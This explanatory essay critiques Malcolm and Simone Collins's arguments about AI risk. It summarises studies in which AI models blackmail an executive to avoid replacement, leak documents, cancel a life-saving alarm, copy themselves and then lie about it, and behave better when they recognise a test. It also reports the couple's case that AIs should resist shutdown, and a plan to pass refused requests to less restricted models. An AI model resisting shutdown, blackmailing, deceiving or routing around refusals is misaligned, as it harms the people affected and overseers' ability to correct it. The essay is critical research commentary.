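In a 2026 episode, *We Made AI Too Based*, Malcolm tested Rhodes, a deliberately right-wing model that a fan of the show built and RFAB.ai now offers. He said repeatedly that its answers weren't his opinions. When its answers disputed the established figure of about six million Jewish deaths in the Holocaust, he used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to argue the other side, and he noticed that Rhodes had underestimated the killing late in the war. But he also said that the six million figure had probably been inflated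 a little, given the incentives of academics and museums. Historians derive the figure from population, deportation and killing records, so those incentives are poor grounds for doubting it.

Rhodes also claimed that only 6 per cent of some 329,000 new hires at big American companies in 2020 and 2021 were white. Simone checked this with SuperSearch, a feature of RFAB.ai that runs several AI searches against each other. It returned that white workers accounted for 6 per cent of *net job growth*, and she took the claim as confirmed. Neither host noticed that net job growth differs from hiring because it subtracts the people who leave. If a firm hires 60 white people and 40 others while 59 white employees retire, white people get 60 per cent of the jobs but account for only one of the 41 positions added, or about 2 per cent.

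Other plans remain unfulfilled. Malcolm wanted to use Rhodes for a new version of Tay, the chatbot Microsoft took offline 16 hours after its launch in 2016, and to have it appear on a live stream. There is no sign yet of agents earning a living, or of the refuge he described in 2025. Under that plan, AIs afraid of losing their autonomy could move to the couple's servers if they paid and joined the Covenant of the Sons of Man, the couple's proposed pact between humans and AIs to protect each other's autonomy. The closest feature on the site is "AI Identity Protection", an option for users to host an AI themselves.

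### Why AI took hold

Malcolm traces his interest in AI to his training. In an August 2023 episode, he said that his college thesis and first job were both on brain-computer interfaces. That would explain why he so readily compares AI models with brains. This background gives him less authority on how the models work, since reading signals from neurons is different from training a language model.

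In *Our Political Philosophy*, the couple also said that AI and falling birth rates would both transform human culture whatever anyone did, so the sensible course was to plan around them. But AI could greatly weaken their economic case for more babies, which depends on a shortage of workers. In May 2023 they were already discussing whether AI would make whole classes of workers unnecessary. If it does, they would have to rely on their wish to preserve different cultures.

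Malcolm's most heartfelt reason is that families like his and AIs have the same enemies. He puts parents who select embryos in an "augmented human camp", and says that many people want to eradicate both them and AI out of hatred for anything different. "We are each other's only friends," he told any AIs that might be listening. The idea appeared early in the show, in the May 2023 episode on class, which predicted the rise of genetically modified underdogs who use AI. But his example of the hatred was *Star Trek*, in which humans outlaw genetic enhancement and want to take an android apart. The couple's real critics call embryo selection eugenics and want less of it, which is very different from wanting to kill anyone.

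Malcolm also thinks that AI is changing who has influence. In *How Europe's Relation With AI Is Erasing It From History*, the couple argue that reputations now depend less on search engines and more on what AI models have absorbed, and that European privacy law is removing Europe's culture from that material. They advise people to build a distinctive presence online. The couple would benefit from this change because they publish hours of transcribed conversation every week, and they now also have an AI product to advertise.

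## What do they argue about AI risk, and how well do the arguments hold up?

Most of what the Collinses say about AI risk responds to Yudkowsky. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, a March 2023 essay for Time magazine, he argued that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die. He wrote that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human lives, and that it could kill people without hating them because it would have other uses for the matter they are made of. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments, and said countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The podcaster Liron Shapira defends such strikes as a way to enforce a treaty, used only if someone breaks it.

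The forecast reflects a worry that a trained mind may end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, explained this on Clearer Thinking with the example of human appetite. An observer of early humans would have seen them eating roughly the foods that kept them healthy, though their enthusiasm for honeycomb might have been a warning sign. The mismatch between appetite and health became obvious only when people were clever enough to create new options for themselves. Soares thinks AI becomes worrying at the same point.

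### Do smarter minds want the same things?

In September 2023 the Collinses released an episode in which Malcolm argued nearly the reverse, that the safest course is to build advanced AI sooner. His reasoning comes to this:

1. As minds become more intelligent, they converge on one utility function, a rule that ranks outcomes by how much an agent wants them.
2. That function overlaps with human values, so a very advanced AI is unlikely to treat humanity as a threat.
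3. A less advanced AI hasn't converged yet, which makes it more dangerous.
4. Developers should therefore get through the less advanced stage quickly.

The usual objection is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it that name in 2012. In decision theory, an agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, Σ P(*o*|*a*) × U(*o*), where P is the probability of each outcome *o* and U is how much the agent wants it. A more intelligent agent estimates P better and considers more actions, but nothing in the formula makes it revise U. A chess program, for example, still plays to win as it gets stronger.

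But the thesis is only about which minds are possible. Malcolm could accept it and still say that the minds people actually build, which are built from human writing, all converge. So the dispute depends on evidence, and he offers two kinds.

Malcolm Collins says that more advanced models care more about preserving themselves, and that he predicted this two decades ago. He insists that this is "utility convergence" and not instrumental convergence, the older idea that agents with different final goals will seek the same means. But an AI with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of collecting stamps would both fail if switched off, so both have a reason to resist. We therefore can't tell from self-preservation alone which kind of convergence is happening.

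One experiment comes closer to showing whether an AI values its survival for its own sake or only as a means to its goals. If only as a means, it should accept being replaced by a better model with the same goals. By Malcolm's reading of Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail 86 per cent of the time when facing such a replacement. This is his best evidence, but in a passage he read aloud, the researchers were unsure how much of the behaviour came from a real desire to survive, how much from bad reasoning about the company's interests and how much from suspicion of the set-up.

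Even a real desire to survive would be the wrong sort of convergence. If Claude wants Claude to continue and Gemini wants Gemini to continue, they have similar desires but want different outcomes, which could conflict.

Malcolm's other evidence is that a model trained to behave immorally starts writing worse code, and that a model trained to write bad code starts behaving immorally. He thinks this is very good for safety because it suggests that competence and decency go together. But it could as easily be bad news, because if some training on bad code is enough to make a model behave immorally, intelligence does not lead to good morals on its own.

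Even if Malcolm is right about convergence, it doesn't follow that people would do well out of it. An AI could harm people without seeing them as a threat, as motorway builders harm hedgehogs, and Yudkowsky's argument never required it to feel threatened. A utility function that every possible mind would accept might also say little about humans specifically. The idea also seems at odds with the rest of the couple's thinking. In Based Camp's *Tract 1 Building an Abrahamic Faith*, Malcolm writes that uniting the world under one religion would "silence the voice of God", because God's will is revealed through competing perspectives. One utility function for all advanced minds would be a far more complete monoculture than the urban one he campaigns against.

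Malcolm's case for speed also assumes that haste adds little to the yearly risk, which is a strange assumption about technology that its own makers don't fully understand. If the dangerous period lasts ten years, with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in each, the total risk is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Getting through it in five years would cut that to about 10 per cent. But if developers in a hurry test less, and the yearly risk doubles to 4 per cent, the total is back to about 18 per cent. Simone debated the odds of extinction with him in the same episode, so the optimism is best taken as his and not as the couple's joint position.

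### Do language models think like people?

By 2025 Malcolm was relying more on a second argument, and here Simone largely agrees with him. It starts from large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next:

1. Human brains also work by predicting what comes next, and the two kinds of system are alike in structure.
2. A language model will therefore react to threats much as a person would.
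3. People who face death or captivity fight back.
4. So AI behaviour is predictable, and the dangerous policy is to shut AIs down or limit their autonomy.

For the first premise, Malcolm Collins cites work in neuroscience. One study found that people's brains predict the next word in natural speech hundreds of milliseconds before they hear it. Another found that language models could predict nearly all of the explainable variation (the part that isn't noise) in people's neural responses to sentences. These are striking results about language, but a model can predict brain activity without working like a brain, because both may be tracking the same features of a sentence, such as how surprising each word is. The studies also cover only a small part of what brains do. Malcolm himself says that AI lacks our biological drive towards pleasure, and if so, it presumably lacks our evolved fear of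 death too. Any drive to protect itself would have to come from somewhere else, most likely from the many stories in its training text about characters trying not to die.

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection. In his short 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he pointed out that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Someone can easily multiply two large primes and post the product online, followed by the primes. A model that has to predict the primes from the product must factor it, which the writer never had to do. Training therefore pushes a model towards abilities that people lack, and doesn't guarantee that its internal workings will be like a person's.

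Malcolm replies that the models plainly do act like people. He has a point, since chatbots are far more human in manner than the AIs theorists imagined in the 1990s. He cites Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) as proof.

### What Anthropic tested

In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 controlled a real computer while playing "Alex", an email agent at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Its instructions were to promote American industrial competitiveness. It read that a new system with a more global outlook would replace it at 5 p.m., and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the switch, was having an affair. With seven minutes left, it sent Johnson a veiled threat.

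The researchers then moved to text-only versions, which they could run many times. They deliberately closed off the peaceful options. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and his likely successors agreed with him. In the version closest to the demonstration, with both a threat of replacement and a conflict over goals, the 16 models blackmailed him at these rates:

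| Developer | Blackmail rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 96%; Sonnet 3.6, 87%; Sonnet 3.5, 86%; Sonnet 4, 79%; Sonnet 3.7, 65%; Opus 3, 51%; Haiku 3.5, 10% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 96%; Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, 80%; GPT-4.5 Preview, 67%; GPT-4o, 15% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta, 80% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1, 79% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, 9% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick, about 0% |

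No model misbehaved when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. Anthropic also said that it knew of no such misbehavior in real use, and that models generally preferred ethical means when they had them. But according to Fortune (2025), the researchers saw the consistency across companies' models as a sign of "a more fundamental risk from agentic large language models". Malcolm sees it as a sign of shared humanity.

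Much of what Malcolm told listeners is accurate. He gave the headline rates correctly and was right that nobody told the models to blackmail anyone and that Claude behaved worse when it said the situation was real. His opening claim, that most major models would try to kill an executive to avoid being shut down, needs more context than he gave it. It refers to a separate scenario in which a model could cancel an alarm that might save the executive's life. Anthropic calls that set-up more extreme and more artificial than the others, and VentureBeat reported potentially lethal actions only "in extreme scenarios". Malcolm rightly corrected Simone when she described cancelling the alarm as passive.

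Malcolm Collins also made mistakes, including a serious one about blackmail rates. To show that models regard a loss of autonomy as equivalent to murder, he cited rates of 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4, 79 per cent for DeepSeek and 80 per cent for Grok, and said they applied to AIs that would only have their autonomy reduced. Those figures, which appear in the table above, are for models that faced replacement as well as a conflict over goals. He was almost certainly looking at the wrong chart. Anthropic does list restrictions on autonomy among the threats that can trigger bad behaviour, so the effect may be real. But his figures don't measure its size, and his advice against limiting AIs relies heavily on them.

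Malcolm also made a smaller mistake, which exaggerated how single-minded Claude was. He said that only one of the five options Claude wrote out in the demonstration wasn't blackmail. But two were harmless (doing nothing and asking Johnson to talk), and two others would have exposed the affair without demanding anything.

The claim that self-preservation grows as models advance doesn't fit the table well either. Anthropic's four Sonnet models, from oldest to newest, had blackmail rates of 86, 87, 65 and 79 per cent. Qwen3 and Llama 4, among the newest models in the study, had the lowest rates. Anyone who argues that models behave like people, and that people predictably defend themselves, has to explain why the same prompt produced rates from zero to 96 per cent.

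The most awkward result for the couple comes from another scenario, in which the model faced no threat. A military contractor guaranteed that it would keep its job and its freedom, and only the company's strategy changed. Every model still leaked confidential documents to a competitor at least some of the time. Malcolm read out rates of 99 per cent for a GPT model and 100 per cent for both of Google's. He was pleased, because he wants an AI to betray a company that turns evil. But this company had only changed its strategy, and the models had no proof that the request really came from the competitor. Malcolm also read aloud Anthropic's conclusion that taking care not to antagonise a model doesn't remove the risk, which comes close to directly refuting his advice.

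Malcolm makes a sharper point about an earlier study by Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI models for deception. Apollo gave models goals such as spreading renewable energy, told them that nothing else mattered, and let them discover that the company planned to replace them with a model that put profit first. Some copied themselves over the replacement and then lied about it. Malcolm noticed that the AI's goal was always good and the humans were always the villains. He suspects that a model wouldn't pursue a vicious goal as hard, because training data contains little nefarious material. His suspicion is reasonable, and researchers could test it. But it wouldn't reassure Yudkowsky, who fears a powerful system that nobody can correct, whatever its intentions.

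All of these models are now obsolete, so the blackmail rates from mid-2025 are a weak guide to current systems. Even a much lower score from a newer model would need careful interpretation, because Claude behaved better when it said it was in a test. If its successors do the same, some of any improvement may occur only because they recognise the test.

### The Covenant of the Sons of Man

Malcolm doesn't think goodwill alone will keep people safe. His third argument is for an alliance:

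1. An AI that improves itself explosively and seizes control would threaten other AIs as much as humans.
2. Humans and other AIs therefore have a common interest in stopping it.
3. A large network of independent agents could spot such an AI early and restrain it.
4. People should build autonomous agents quickly and bring them into a pact.

Members of the pact, the Covenant of the Sons of Man, protect the autonomy of every intelligence descended from humanity, including AIs and animals that people have made intelligent, unless its actions would eventually threaten the autonomy of the others. Endless self-copying would break the rule. Malcolm first said that a violator would have to be "eradicated". Simone suggested only withdrawing support, and he settled on "constrained".

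The Covenant would also bar a company that has created an autonomous AI from shutting it down unless it was actively harming the company, on the grounds that running one costs so little. To stop the number of AIs growing without limit, the memories of several could be merged into one. The shutdown rule is the least cautious part of the scheme. Switching off a system that merely looks suspicious is one of the easiest safeguards to use, but the Covenant would make a company wait for harm first.

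Malcolm said in 2025 that a religious text for AIs on this subject was coming, and he presented the tract to them in February 2026. It draws on Techno-Puritanism, the religion the couple created. The first tract in the series starts with a question for their children: if our descendants are alive in a million years, will they seem more like men or more like gods? Malcolm answers that they will be gods, and that such a being may stand outside time and may be guiding history towards its own creation. He presents the older Abrahamic faiths as partial views of this being, like the flat shadows of a solid cube. Techno-Puritanism treats improving human intellect by "genetic and synthetic means" as a religious duty, so embryo selection and AI are both part of the same plan.

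Collins and Collins, in *The Technology Behind the Soul (Mysticism, Tech, & Witches)*, add that only the material world exists and that God's acts are technology nobody understands yet. On that view, no immaterial soul separates people from machines, and an AI can belong to humanity's line of descent as fully as a child can. They reject mysticism because they think people predict the world less well on drugs or through meditation than with a sober mind, and because mystics who disagree can only defer to whoever is most charismatic. The first tract would probably do badly on the same test of prediction, because its "Agents of Providence" nudge quantum events too subtly for anyone to notice, so the idea makes no specific predictions. Malcolm does say his religious ideas are more like hypotheses and may be wrong.

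Preaching to AIs makes some sense, because language models learn from text and the couple publish their transcripts. But one podcast transcript is a tiny part of a model's training data, if it gets in at all.

The alliance starts from a premise that Yudkowsky shares. Simone pointed out that he also expects a superintelligence to see rival AIs as a danger and try to stop them. But he draws a different conclusion. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He thought the natural outcome was that the twenty would cooperate with each other and leave people out, because humans couldn't reason reliably about the AIs' code and so couldn't take part in the bargain.

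The couple could reply that every AI will one day be weaker than its successors, so an AI that lets the strong abandon the weak sets a precedent for its own treatment. The argument is decent as long as newer AIs keep overtaking older ones. It fails once one AI, or a group of them, is strong enough to stop anyone from building a successor, which is the situation Yudkowsky fears.

AIs have not shown much solidarity so far, either. The model that overwrote its replacement in Apollo's test broke the Covenant twice, by destroying another AI and by copying itself. The Collinses have also discussed a "village" of AI agents where, according to Malcolm, the others were about to vote out a Claude model for not doing its share of the work.

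A coalition is safer than a single guard only if its members don't all fail together. If five agents restrain a rogue by majority vote, and each has a 2 per cent chance of siding with it, the rogue wins about once in 13,000 attempts when their failures are independent. If a shared flaw makes them always fail together, it wins once in 50, as often as against a single guard. Mixing models from different companies might not help much, since in Anthropic's blackmail experiment one model from each of five companies blackmailed the same fictional executive at least 79 per cent of the time. Members of the Covenant would be protecting themselves, which might make them more vigilant. But Malcolm's plan assumes that agents will react against another agent's violation, and neither Anthropic's experiment nor Apollo's test of self-copying examined whether they would.

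There is also some doubt about who would be making the promise. Malcolm argues that an AI's identity lies in its memories, because software can swap the underlying model in the middle of a conversation without the AI noticing. He planned for RFAB.ai's agents to swap models in this way, passing requests that one model refused on safety grounds to a less restricted one. The promise would then be a line in a memory file, and how the agent acted on it would depend on which model was running. By Anthropic's figures, the chance of blackmail was 9 per cent with Qwen3 and 96 per cent with Claude Opus 4 when both were given the same emails.
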